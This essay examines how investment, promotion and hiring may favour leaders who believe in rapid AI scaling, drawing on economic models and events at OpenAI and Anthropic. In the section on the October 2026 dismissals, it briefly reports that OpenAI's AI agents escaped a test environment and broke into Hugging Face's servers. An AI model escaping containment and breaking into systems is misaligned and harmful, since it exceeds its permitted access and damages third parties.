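Venture capital, the business of buying stakes in young companies, relies on a few large successes to outweigh many failures. A company with a 50 percent chance of returning three times the money invested, and otherwise nothing, returns $1.50 per dollar on average. A company with only a 3 percent chance of success, but which would return a hundred times the money if it succeeded, returns $3 per dollar on average. An investor who could fund only one company might well choose the first. An investor with a hundred companies of the second kind can expect about three successes, has a 95 percent chance of at least one, and can lose no more on each failure than the money put into it.

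The founder can't spread the risk, because she has only one company. Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, found that almost three quarters of American founders backed by venture capital received nothing when their companies were sold or closed. A founder who judges the odds as realistically as the investor does may therefore prefer the first plan, or a salaried job. One who believes that the second plan has a 30 percent chance will gladly pursue it. Even an investor who knows that the true figure is 3 percent can do better with her than with the realist, because her mistake leads her to take a gamble that is worthwhile for the investor.

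This can harm other people if investors and founders don't bear all the losses. Suppose the second plan also carries a 1 percent chance of causing outsiders harm equal to 500 times the stake. Each dollar invested is still worth $3 to the investor, but the expected cost to other people is $5. This cost is an externality because it falls on people who didn't make the decision. An investor who picks founders by expected return has no financial reason to ask whether they underestimate this cost, and may earn less by preferring founders who don't underestimate it.

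The argument has two limits in frontier AI. First, it depends on investments being able to return enormous multiples, which only early investors can hope for. When SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, agreed to invest in OpenAI in 2025, the deal valued the company at $300 billion, so a hundredfold return would have required a value of $30 trillion. Second, it depends on failures being largely independent. A fund that holds several AI companies could lose most of them at once if demand for AI fell short, in which case a hundred stakes would offer much less protection than the arithmetic implies. The case for funding optimists is therefore strongest in a company's first years, when the founder's beliefs also shape it most.

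### Contracts between people who disagree about the odds

Investors can also profit from a founder's optimism through the terms of the contract. Suppose a project needs $3 million and will be worth $10 million if it succeeds and $2 million if it fails. The investor thinks success has a 50 percent chance, and the founder thinks 90 percent. The investor could ask for $6 million on success and nothing on failure. He would expect to receive $3 million, just enough to cover his outlay, while the founder would expect to pay $5.4 million. Or he could ask for $4 million on success and the whole $2 million on failure. He would still expect $3 million, but the founder would now expect to pay only $3.8 million. She gladly gives up the money from a failure she doesn't expect. A realistic founder would see no saving, and if she disliked risk, she would prefer to keep some money if the project failed.

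Landier and Thesmar (2009), in *Financial Contracting with Optimistic Entrepreneurs*, modeled a version of this in which founders can raise money only by borrowing. Realists choose long-term debt, which evens out what they receive in good times and bad, while optimists choose short-term debt, which works as a bet on the project's success. Short-term debt also comes due early, so the lender can insist on a change of plan if things go badly. In an earlier version, Landier and Thesmar explain that lenders want this power because optimism, though it may make founders work harder, also makes them give too little weight to bad news and so adapt too late.

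They tested the model on a large dataset on French entrepreneurs. Founders whose expectations proved too high used more short-term debt, even after the two economists controlled for the firms' risk. The errors also tended to persist, as they must if excess optimism among new founders is to last.

Their model shows how investors can accept optimistic founders and even gain from them. But in the model both optimists and realists get funded, on different terms, so investors have less need to choose between them if the market prices optimism well.

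The safeguards in such contracts also respond only to poor financial results. Loan agreements often include covenants, which transfer control to the lender under stated conditions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Managerial Optimism and Debt Covenants* (2020) describes the usual kind, which lets a lender intervene, and even close a project down, when earnings or another accounting figure falls below a threshold. A founder who is too optimistic about revenue will eventually trigger such a covenant, but one who is too optimistic about the safety of a profitable product won't.

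Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, asked why overconfident founders survive when overconfidence hurts them on average. In their model, people decide in turn and can see what earlier people did. Sensible people soon start to copy the crowd, so their choices no longer reveal what they privately know. Overconfident people trust their own information too much and keep acting on it, so others can learn from their choices. Groups with a few such people can do better than groups with none, although the overconfident members do worse.

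Overconfidence here means overrating one's own information, not being optimistic. An overconfident pessimist would ignore the crowd just as readily, and might refuse to build AI when everyone else was building it. The benefit to the group also depends on the lone experimenter bearing the harm from a failed experiment. If a failure at a frontier AI company could harm the whole group, the model doesn't show that the group would gain.

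### Investors who see only the projects that went ahead

So far the investors have known the odds. Jehiel's investors don't, and they learn from a record that is missing every project nobody funded.

Suppose that opening a business costs 6, and that half of all businesses are lucrative and pay 10 while the other half pay nothing. An investor forms an impression of a business before deciding whether to fund it. A lucrative business is equally likely to look good or middling, and a poor one is equally likely to look bad or middling. Different investors notice different things, so the same business may look good to one and middling to another. An investor who knows these facts will fund only businesses that look good, because a middling one is as likely to be poor as lucrative and so pays 5 on average, which is 1 less than it costs.

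A newcomer who doesn't know the odds judges a new business by looking up past businesses that gave the same impression. If experts made all the earlier decisions, every business on record is lucrative, because experts funded only what looked good to them. Half of those businesses look middling to the newcomer, who concludes that middling businesses always pay 10, funds one, and loses money on average.

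The mistake shrinks but doesn't vanish when everyone invests in this naive way. Naive investors fund some poor businesses, whose bad results then appear on the record. In this example, two thirds of the middling businesses on record are now lucrative, so their average payoff appears to be 6.67. Because that is still above the cost of 6, everyone keeps funding projects that really pay 5. Jehiel concludes that a larger share of expert investors leaves a more misleading record, so newcomers do worse.

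He suggests that this could explain why *With a Little Help from My (Random) Friends* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2013) found that business students became entrepreneurs less often when more of their classmates had already started businesses. If those classmates had started businesses more or less at random, their stories would include the failures that a record of well-chosen projects leaves out. In an extension of the model, each generation learns from the one before it, and enthusiasm can rise and fall in cycles.

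The bias depends on investors forming separate impressions, which is doubtful in frontier AI. There are few frontier companies, and investors follow the same news about them and often the same famous backers, so their impressions are probably much alike. The missing record matters more when an investor is deciding whether a slower frontier company could be profitable. If earlier investors turned such proposals away, there is little evidence of how slower companies fare, and the belief that only fast companies succeed could survive untested.

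### What investors choose by

Theory shows why investors might prefer optimists. Studies of their actual choices mostly find them looking at something else.

Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017), in *Attracting Early-Stage Investors*, ran a field experiment on AngelList, a website where young companies raise money. They sent about 17,000 emails presenting 21 companies to some 4,500 investors. They randomly varied which facts each investor saw about the founding team, the company's progress and its existing investors, and included only impressive facts. Without information on the team, about 16.5 percent of recipients clicked to learn more. Adding it raised the figure by 2.2 percentage points, or 13 percent. Information about progress or existing investors made no clear difference on average, although inexperienced investors did respond to it. Because the facts were assigned at random, the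 difference must be due to the information itself. But clicking did not commit investors to anything, and the facts about founders were mainly where they had studied and worked.

*How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall, Kaplan and Strebulaev, 2020) reports a survey of 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. The management team was an important factor in choosing investments for 95 percent of them, and the most important factor for 47 percent. About two thirds said they looked for ability in a team, 60 percent mentioned industry experience, and 54 percent mentioned passion. Nearly a third of early-stage investors did not forecast companies' cash flows. Investors may not know their own reasons, and few would tell a researcher that they look for people who overrate their chances.

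Hu and Ma (2021), in *Persuading Investors*, came closer to measuring confidence. They used software to score facial expression, tone of voice and choice of words in more than a thousand video pitches to accelerators, programmes that give new companies a little money and training. Founders who seemed more positive, meaning warmer and more passionate, were more likely to get funded. Yet among the funded companies, those with more positive pitches did worse on average afterwards. In a separate experiment, Hu and Ma found that delivery influenced investors mainly by giving them inaccurate beliefs about the company. This doesn't fit well with the idea that investors understand the odds and knowingly back optimists for their rare large wins. The poor average results don't rule that idea out, however, because an average can hide a few huge successes.

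In *Entrepreneur Passion and Preparedness in Business Plan Presentations*, Chen, Yao and Kotha (2009) reported that investors' decisions depended on how well prepared founders seemed, not on how passionate they seemed. Founders' manner may matter more to accelerators, which choose among very early companies from short videos. The evidence that investors respond to credentials is strong, but the evidence that they respond to enthusiasm is mixed.

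None of these studies varied what founders believed about their technology. To learn whether investors select for belief itself, a researcher would have to show them equally able founders who have the same plan but different views of its dangers, and see whom they fund. Without such a test, talent and ambition could explain most of the apparent preference for believers. Ambitious people propose large companies, able people persuade others that they can build them, and both may happen to be hopeful about AI.

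Investors who choose founders by their credentials can still end up favoring believers. An investor who wants to fund a new frontier AI company will look for people who have trained frontier models, and nearly all of them learned to do it at the existing companies. If believers are more likely to join those companies, as Field and colleagues' interviewees said, the pool of qualified founders already has a disproportionate share of believers. An investor who checks only CVs would then reproduce that imbalance without adding to it.

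Investors also select founders by their business plans. Funding a frontier AI company means funding a plan to build more capable systems, so a founder who refuses to build them won't be funded, however talented she is. Founders with grave fears about AI can still raise money if they are willing to build it. Investors have put billions of dollars into Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs, whose founders have either warned of AI's dangers or rejected the industry's main method. Most investors seem to view AI favorably. In a poll by the nonprofit Just Capital, reported by Quartz, 80 percent of investors and 93 percent of corporate leaders thought AI would be net positive for society, compared with 58 percent of the public. The investors polled were not AI specialists, but an investor who thinks AI is harmful is presumably less likely to become one.

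### Choosing a leader and setting terms for one

Investors can change the kind of organisation a company is without replacing its leader, by attaching conditions to their money.

SoftBank's investment in OpenAI is the clearest case. When SoftBank agreed at the end of March 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business and investors' profits were capped. SoftBank told its shareholders that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete a restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI completed one in October. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and investors received ordinary shares with no profit cap. The nonprofit kept about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint the board.

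SoftBank was only partly responsible for the change. OpenAI had published a plan to restructure in December 2024, and two months earlier Reuters had reported that investors in a previous round could ask for their money back if the company did not convert within two years. SoftBank's condition tied money and a date to a change OpenAI already intended to make. Investors also did not get everything that had been proposed. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped the part of its plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control.

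Altman was chief executive before and after the deal. In that deal, nobody selected him for his beliefs, and he didn't have to change his mind about AI for it to go through. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, did expect rapid progress, and told shareholders in June 2024 that AI ten thousand times smarter than humans would arrive within ten years. But an investor without such expectations could have set the same condition, because a stake without a cap on profits is worth more.

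Terms like these can filter out leaders who resist them. A chief executive who refused to restructure would have had to raise up to $20 billion elsewhere or build more slowly, and a board that wanted neither would have had a reason to look for a replacement.

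## Who is hired, promoted and removed inside AI companies

Unlike founders, most executives were promoted within their company or hired from another because a board or a boss preferred them to other candidates. Boards can't directly observe how well a manager understands the risks she takes, so they judge her largely by her results, which gives bold managers an advantage.

### Why overconfident managers win promotion

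Goel and Thakor (2008) modelled this advantage in *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*. In their model, several managers compete to become chief executive. The overconfident ones overestimate the precision of their information, so they underestimate the danger of risky projects and take bigger gambles than they realise. Bigger gambles produce more very good results and more very bad ones. A board that promotes managers for very good results will therefore promote a disproportionate number of overconfident people, even if it is rational and wants only to maximise the company's value.

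Suppose a board is choosing which of ten equally able managers to promote, with each manager's results averaging zero. Eight take ordinary risks, and their results have a standard deviation of 1. The other two take more risk without knowing it, and their results have a standard deviation of 2. Each of the eight has a 2.3 percent chance of a result above 2, while each of the other two has a 15.9 percent chance. Those two are a fifth of the group but produce about 64 percent of the expected results above 2 and more than 99 percent of those above 4. They also produce the same shares of the results below −2 and −4, but managers with those results don't get promoted.

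If the board promotes whoever had the single best result, one of the two bold managers wins about 43 percent of the time. Large companies promote this way at several levels, and the effect builds up. If four of the ten candidates at the next level are bold, one of those four wins about 69 percent of the time. In real companies ability also varies, so boards are right to treat a good result as some evidence of skill, but they can't easily tell skill from a gamble that succeeded.

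In Goel and Thakor's model, a chief executive's overconfidence helps shareholders only up to a point. Executives have much of their wealth and reputation tied up in one company, so they tend to be more cautious than shareholders would like, and a little overconfidence corrects for that. Too much leads to bad investments, and overconfident chief executives also spend too little on gathering information. The board in the model therefore dismisses chief executives who are extremely overconfident or extremely diffident.

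But that limit applies only to mistakes that cost investors money, so a chief executive who underestimates a danger to the public may seem to be doing an excellent job for years.

Overconfidence is also different from believing in rapid scaling. The contest favours believers in scaling only if the most impressive results come from building more capable systems. That seems likely at a frontier AI company, where a manager can point to a new model or a jump in revenue within months. A manager who spent the same months preventing an accident has little to show if none happens.

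### How boards choose in practice

Studies of ordinary companies partly support the model. Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs*, measured executives' confidence by what they did with their share options. Executives already depend heavily on their employer's fortunes, so such measures usually assume that those who keep valuable options they could cash in are unusually hopeful about the company. Firms with overconfident executives tended to appoint their next chief executive from inside, and firms that appointed from inside were more likely to pick a more confident candidate.

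Overconfident executives were more likely to get the top job where the board was entrenched or its members were busy. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that such boards may mistake luck for skill when a confident executive's risks pay off. This finding fits the contest described above but suggests that part of the effect comes from inattentive boards, whereas in Goel and Thakor's model the board promotes overconfident managers even when it is paying full attention.

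*Who shall succeed?* offers contrary evidence. It sorts managers into overconfident, rational and diffident types, and finds that after a normal retirement, boards tend to pick someone of the same type as the outgoing chief executive. After a dismissal, they tend to pick a rational successor, whatever the previous chief executive's type. They also tend to choose rational successors in recessions and when the company is changing strategy.

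The two sets of findings can both be right, because boards may let overconfidence build up while things go well and correct it after a failure. If so, boards at frontier AI companies have had few occasions to correct it, since revenue and capabilities there have mostly grown quickly. The usual measure of overconfidence would also work badly at these companies, because it would count people who held on to shares in OpenAI or Anthropic as overconfident, even though holding on has made many of them rich.

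### How a leader's conviction attracts similar staff

A company can promote only people who have joined it, and who joins depends partly on what the manager believes. Van den Steen modelled this in 2001 and published the final version in 2005. He defines vision as a manager's very strong belief about the right course for the company. In his model, the employees and the manager start from different priors, so disagreement alone doesn't change their minds.

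An employee chooses between two types of project, A and B, only one of which can succeed. She decides how hard to work on it, and if she comes up with a proposal, the manager decides whether to fund it. The manager approves more proposals of the type he believes in. If the project succeeds, the employee gets part of the revenue. For a given amount of effort, her expected reward is therefore proportional to her own estimate of the probability that this type of project will succeed, multiplied by her manager's estimate.

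Suppose project A would build a much larger model and project B is planned around slower progress. The table compares two employees under a manager who leans towards A and under one who is convinced that A is the right choice.

| Employee | Manager 60 percent sure of A | Manager 90 percent sure of A |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent sure of A | Works on A; motivation 0.48 | Works on A; motivation 0.72 |
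| 80 percent sure of B | Works on B; motivation 0.32 | Works on A; motivation 0.18 |

The convinced manager gets more effort from the believer. The sceptic gives up on B because the manager would almost never approve it, and works half-heartedly on A. At a company whose manager is 90 percent sure of B, the sceptic's motivation would be 0.72. If both companies are hiring, each employee will choose the one whose manager agrees with them, so a manager's strong conviction no longer discourages anybody.

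This is why Van den Steen finds that a board often does best to appoint a manager with stronger beliefs than its own. Such a manager approves some projects that the board would think too expensive, but motivated staff can more than make up for the money lost on them. The advantage grows when a company depends more on its employees' initiative, and shrinks as the market becomes less uncertain. Frontier AI research depends heavily on initiative and is very uncertain. A board that only mildly favours scaling could therefore have good commercial reasons to appoint someone who is sure of it.

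Sorting makes beliefs within each company more uniform, but it doesn't shift the overall beliefs of an industry unless one kind of company is missing. Van den Steen notes that until 1995 Microsoft and Sun, a maker of computers and software, held nearly opposite beliefs about the future of computing. People who disagreed with one could work for the other. Someone who opposes rapid scaling has no such choice among frontier AI companies, because staying at the frontier requires building more capable systems. They have to accept the strategy or work elsewhere, for example at a university or a nonprofit. The founding and funding filters determine which kinds of company exist, and sorting fills those companies with people who can accept their strategies.

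People who study only successful companies may also overrate conviction in leaders. A visionary manager commits the company to one course, so the very best and very worst companies in a market will both tend to have visionary managers.

Van den Steen's *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (2010) gives another reason for caution, because it traces shared beliefs to experience as well as hiring. Employers prefer to hire people who share their beliefs, because they expect such people to make the right decisions. But staff also learn from the same experiences. When a company's strategy succeeds, the employees who saw it succeed have reason to believe in it more, so shared belief can follow success instead of causing it. Agreement about scaling inside AI companies may partly have this origin, since larger models did turn out to be more capable. That result persuaded people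 without filtering anybody out, though it is much stronger evidence about capability than about safety.

### How worried people end up outside

An AI company can end up with few opponents of rapid scaling even if it never asks job candidates their views on it. Interviewers may look for people who fit the culture or seem unlikely to make trouble, and such people may also tend to be comfortable with the company's plans. A company can also put its most worried employees into a separate team that has little contact with the people who build the models. If it gives that team too few resources, its members may quit.

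Employees who object also face a coordination problem. If one researcher refuses to work on a project, the company can usually find someone else, and the project goes ahead, perhaps with a delay or a less skilled replacement. The company might have to stop if everyone who had doubts refused at once, but each of them may reasonably think that refusing alone would achieve little.

These mechanisms are plausible, but flexible enough to explain almost anything. If a company's hiring policy shows no sign of favouring believers, a critic can always suggest that the company favours them in some subtler way. People who study discrimination in hiring have the same difficulty, since employers can discriminate without an explicit policy and investigators can see discrimination where there is none.

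One OpenAI employee said in an online discussion that many people who worry about AI causing human extinction refuse to join the company, and that those who do join often find it stressful, feel sidelined and leave. The employee knew of only one person, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose dismissal might count as punishment for acting on such worries, and described the circumstances as complicated. The employee said most other colleagues have no strong views about where the technology is going and care about their pay, their families and whether the work is interesting.

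One argument is that a company in effect filters out worried people when it sends such strong signals that they don't apply, and those already inside feel sidelined. The mix of beliefs at the company ends up the same no matter who is responsible. Removing the people with strong objections can leave leaders who believe in the plan and a majority who are largely indifferent rather than enthusiastic.

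The same employee said that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year. At that rate, hiring changes the mix of views among staff far more than resignations do, though resignations get most of the attention from journalists. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 employees are worried about rapid scaling, the company doubles in size every year, and only 10 percent of new hires are worried. If 10 percent of each group leaves every year, the worried share falls from 30 to about 12 percent in three years. If worried employees are twice as likely to leave as the others, it falls to about 11 percent, so their higher resignation rate accounts for only about one percentage point of the drop.

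Resignations matter more at the top, where there are few posts and many of the people in them joined early. Losing two or three senior people can change who is available to run the company, so the events at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 are especially relevant.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Greg Brockman, who lost his position as board chair, resigned from the company the same day.

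OpenAI's board had nearly complete formal power over the company. It governed the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business, and investors had no vote on who sat on the board. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat. Yet within five days of removing Altman, the board agreed to bring him back.

Microsoft and OpenAI's employees made OpenAI's board give way. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the removal. The directors couldn't make the staff stay, and OpenAI would have been worth very little without its staff. The threat was credible because Microsoft could supply the salaries and the computing power.

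The staff had several possible reasons to sign, and they all pointed the same way:

- **Money.** OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the board's decision put the sale in doubt.
- **Loyalty.** Altman had hired many of them, and the board had offered little explanation for removing him.
- **Belief.** Many had presumably joined because they liked the direction in which he was taking the company, as Van den Steen's model would predict.

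Pressure from colleagues probably added signatures too. More than nine in ten employees signed, which leaves too few non-signers to work out which motive mattered most. But strong belief in rapid scaling is unlikely to explain all the signatures if most employees have no strong views on it, as the OpenAI employee's account suggests. Staff who cared only about their shares would also have had reason to sign.

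The board and the staff were also probably not fighting about the speed of AI development. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that Altman's removal resulted from a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development. The new board had reason to support Altman's return, but Emmett Shear, whom the old board had appointed interim chief executive, had also said that the old board did not remove Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

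Shear was in charge for only about two days. A few months before his appointment, he had publicly argued for slowing AI development down a great deal, so the old board was willing to appoint a chief executive who held that view. But he still had to accept the company's commercial plan to lead it, and he said he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

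The episode shows that a frontier company's staff and its main supplier of money and computing power can overrule its board. A future board that wanted to replace an enthusiastic leader with a cautious one would have to persuade them or find another way to keep the company running. The episode is weaker evidence about the role of leaders' beliefs. It does not test Stuart Russell's claim that investors would remove a chief executive who slowed down, because Altman had not tried to slow down.

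Altman's removal also changed who could try to remove him again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Altman later rejoined it. In May 2024 Sutskever left the company, as did Jan Leike, who had led a team with him on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised that team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Leike said that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team. This matches the pattern of a separate team that gets too few resources and loses its leaders, though the account of the shortage comes from Leike, who had lost an argument with the company's leadership.

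### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's next dispute of this kind involved three safety researchers it had fired, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (1 October 2026), the company said an investigation had confirmed that they had broken its rules for handling sensitive information and damaged the trust its work depended on.

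They disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluation group. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job and he had received no further details. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure AI systems can be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

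OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It gave no further details about what the researchers had done.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule while doing what they thought their safety work required. A strict confidentiality rule affects people who work with outside evaluators more than other employees, and people who choose that work probably worry more about AI than the average employee. Even if managers enforced the rule fairly, they could therefore remove a disproportionate number of worried people. Judging whether OpenAI enforced it fairly would require knowing how the company treated employees who mishandled similar information for other reasons.

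The dismissals may also affect the employees who remain. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about their departure had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. If so, outsiders would hear less dissent from OpenAI even with no change in its employees' views. A fall in public criticism from inside an AI company is therefore poor evidence that its critics have left or changed their minds.

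### The resignations from Anthropic

Anthropic selected its early staff very differently. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it, largely because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Anthropic is nonetheless at the frontier, so hiring people worried about AI safety is not enough to prevent rapid scaling.

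Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years in all working on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought staff at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He thought staff at Anthropic had, but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. If he is right, the two companies attracted people with different beliefs about the danger, but both groups could accept rapid scaling, at Anthropic mainly for strategic reasons.

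*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. His departure removed one opponent from the company but gave him a much larger audience than he had as an employee.

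Two people who stayed agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought AI had a greater than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade. He added that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

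Marks's remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that promotion weeds out worried people. It is one employee's impression of AI developers in general, though he is well placed to form one. But Anthropic's senior people could be more worried than newcomers even if promotion slightly favoured the less worried. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and its early staff, who came largely from the safety community, have had the most time to rise. Comparing people who joined in the same year would separate the effect of promotion from the effect of joining early.

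Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew, as one would expect from the hiring numbers. The company replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety first and showing that a careful company can succeed commercially.

People who leave don't always do so because they oppose scaling. *Why I Left Anthropic* contains the letter Mrinank Sharma wrote when he resigned in February 2026. He was proud of having helped to develop and deploy defences against the use of AI in bioterrorism. He wrote that staff constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", and that he had seen how hard it was, for himself and the company, to let values govern actions. But he was also concerned about crises other than AI, and he hoped to study poetry. The letter doesn't say that Anthropic should slow down, so it doesn't show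 that he resigned over rapid scaling.

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh explains that he quit Anthropic partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with the company in it. He had joined in October 2024 and come to lead a research infrastructure team. He still thinks Anthropic selects for altruistic employees and leaders, but he sees this as part of the difficulty. People who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises that help it stay ahead.

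He worries that this gives Anthropic a reason to think badly of its competitors, since its case for racing weakens if they are as responsible as it is. Staff at any AI company can justify racing in the same way if they think their employer would use its power better than whoever took its place. They can't all be right, but each company will tend to attract and keep people who think theirs is the exception.

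Zarkesh says few people leave Anthropic. This could mean that most employees are content with its strategy, or that doubters stay for their colleagues, their shares or the chance to influence the company. The views of those who leave are also an imperfect guide to what they believed while there. In the three months after he quit, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people outside the company and became more convinced of some of the reservations that had led him to leave. Comparing his views with those of his former colleagues in November would therefore have shown a wider gap than on the day he resigned.

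## Whether competition rewards accurate beliefs or beliefs that favour growth

Economists have an obvious objection: founding, funding and promotion may all favour optimists, but people who act on false beliefs should lose money and eventually their companies. If so, the leaders who remain after years of competition should be those with the most accurate beliefs, and outsiders would have good reason to trust them.

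The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this objection in 1953. In a passage quoted in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), he argued that a business will prosper and expand if its conduct happens to be consistent with maximising returns, and will otherwise lose resources, whatever its managers' reasons. But he allowed that a losing business could survive on resources from outside. Outside money has paid for much of the growth of frontier AI companies, so competition can't correct their leaders until it has also corrected the investors who support them.

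Alchian had made a more guarded version of the argument three years earlier. He noted that a firm has to beat only its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. He also thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" rather than to careful people who gather facts.

To show how long luck alone can keep someone ahead, Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, each with one player who had led the whole time. A long winning record is therefore weak evidence of skill unless one knows how many people started.

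### What economists have proved

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that markets move wealth towards those with the most accurate beliefs. Economists relied on it for decades before anyone examined it formally, and the first results were mixed. In 1992 Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that if everyone saves at the same rate, the most accurate forecasters do not necessarily end up richest, because attitudes to risk also affect how wealth grows.

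Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) models a market in which people choose how much to save. Among equally patient people, those who make inaccurate predictions are then driven out of the market. Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) extends the result to a much wider class of economies, in which only patience and beliefs determine who survives.

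These results assume that markets are complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible event. Everyone must also be equally patient, or a patient person with false beliefs might outlast an impatient one with true beliefs. The economy's total wealth must stay within fixed limits. Under these conditions, people who disagree effectively bet against each other, and each gives up wealth in the futures they consider unlikely in exchange for more in the futures they expect. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) gives the intuition that rational traders take money from irrational ones in the events that the rational traders think likely.

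Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, work out a simple case in which investors have logarithmic utility. For such an investor, doubling $1,000 is worth as much as doubling $1 million. She spends a fixed share of her wealth each period and divides the rest among the possible outcomes in proportion to how likely she thinks they are. For two such investors, A and B, who are equally patient:

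average change per period in log(A's wealth ÷ B's wealth) = D(p‖q_B) − D(p‖q_A)

Here p is the true probabilities, and q_A and q_B are the two investors' beliefs. D is the Kullback–Leibler distance, which measures how far a belief q is from the truth. It is the average of log(p/q) over all outcomes, weighted by p, and it is zero when the belief is exactly right and positive otherwise. A therefore gains on B, on average, whenever A's beliefs are closer to the truth, even if both are wrong.

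### A crash with a 10 percent chance

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a crash in any year. Investor A believes the chance is 10 percent, and Investor B believes it is 1 percent. They start with equal wealth and can bet each year on whether a crash will happen.

A puts 90 percent of her stake on a calm year and B puts 99 percent of his, so each calm year raises B's wealth relative to A's by 10 percent. A has 10 percent on a crash and B has only 1 percent, so a crash cuts his wealth relative to hers to a tenth of what it was. D is zero for A because her belief is exactly right. For B it is 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.99), or about 0.144. In the long run, A's wealth relative to B's therefore grows by about 15.5 percent a year (e^0.144 ≈ 1.155).

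But the long run can take a while to arrive:

| Years since the start | Chance that B is richer than A | B's wealth relative to A's if no crash has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 35% | 2.6 times |
| 20 | 12% | 6.7 times |
| 50 | 3% | 117 times |
| 100 | under 1% | about 13,800 times |

After five years, B, who holds the false belief, is more likely than not to be ahead. He needs about 24 calm years to make up for each crash but gets only nine on average, so he almost certainly falls behind in the long run. Yet the ratio of B's wealth to A's stays at exactly 1 when averaged over every possible history, because a few extremely lucky histories offset all the ones in which he is ruined. Investors who look for rare large wins are drawn to bets like this.

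In this model, the price of a bet on a crash is the average of the two investors' beliefs about how likely a crash is, weighted by wealth. It starts at 5.5 percent and falls to about 4.4 percent after five calm years, because B now has more of the money. The price then implies a lower chance of a crash, although neither investor has changed their mind.

That drift is reasonable. Blume and Easley show that wealth moves between investors in the same way that probability moves between theories under Bayes' rule. If an onlooker at first thought A and B equally likely to be right, then after five calm years they should put the chance that B is right at 62 percent. B's success is therefore weak evidence for his view.

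### How accurate investors can lose

Even with perfect markets, an accurate investor can lose to one who reinvests more. In the logarithmic case, patience is the share of wealth that an investor doesn't spend. If A reinvests 80 percent of her wealth each year and B reinvests 95 percent, B's extra saving adds about 0.172 a year to the logarithm of his wealth relative to A's, while his mistake about crashes subtracts 0.144, so he wins in the long run. A belief that leads investors to reinvest nearly all their wealth can therefore beat a more accurate belief that doesn't.

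Selection also works less reliably in an economy that keeps growing, because attitudes to risk start to matter again. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) models investors who disagree about how fast the economy will grow. If the investors are otherwise alike, those with wrong beliefs eventually lose out, but the process is "excessively slow". If their preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs stay far from the truth can come to dominate.

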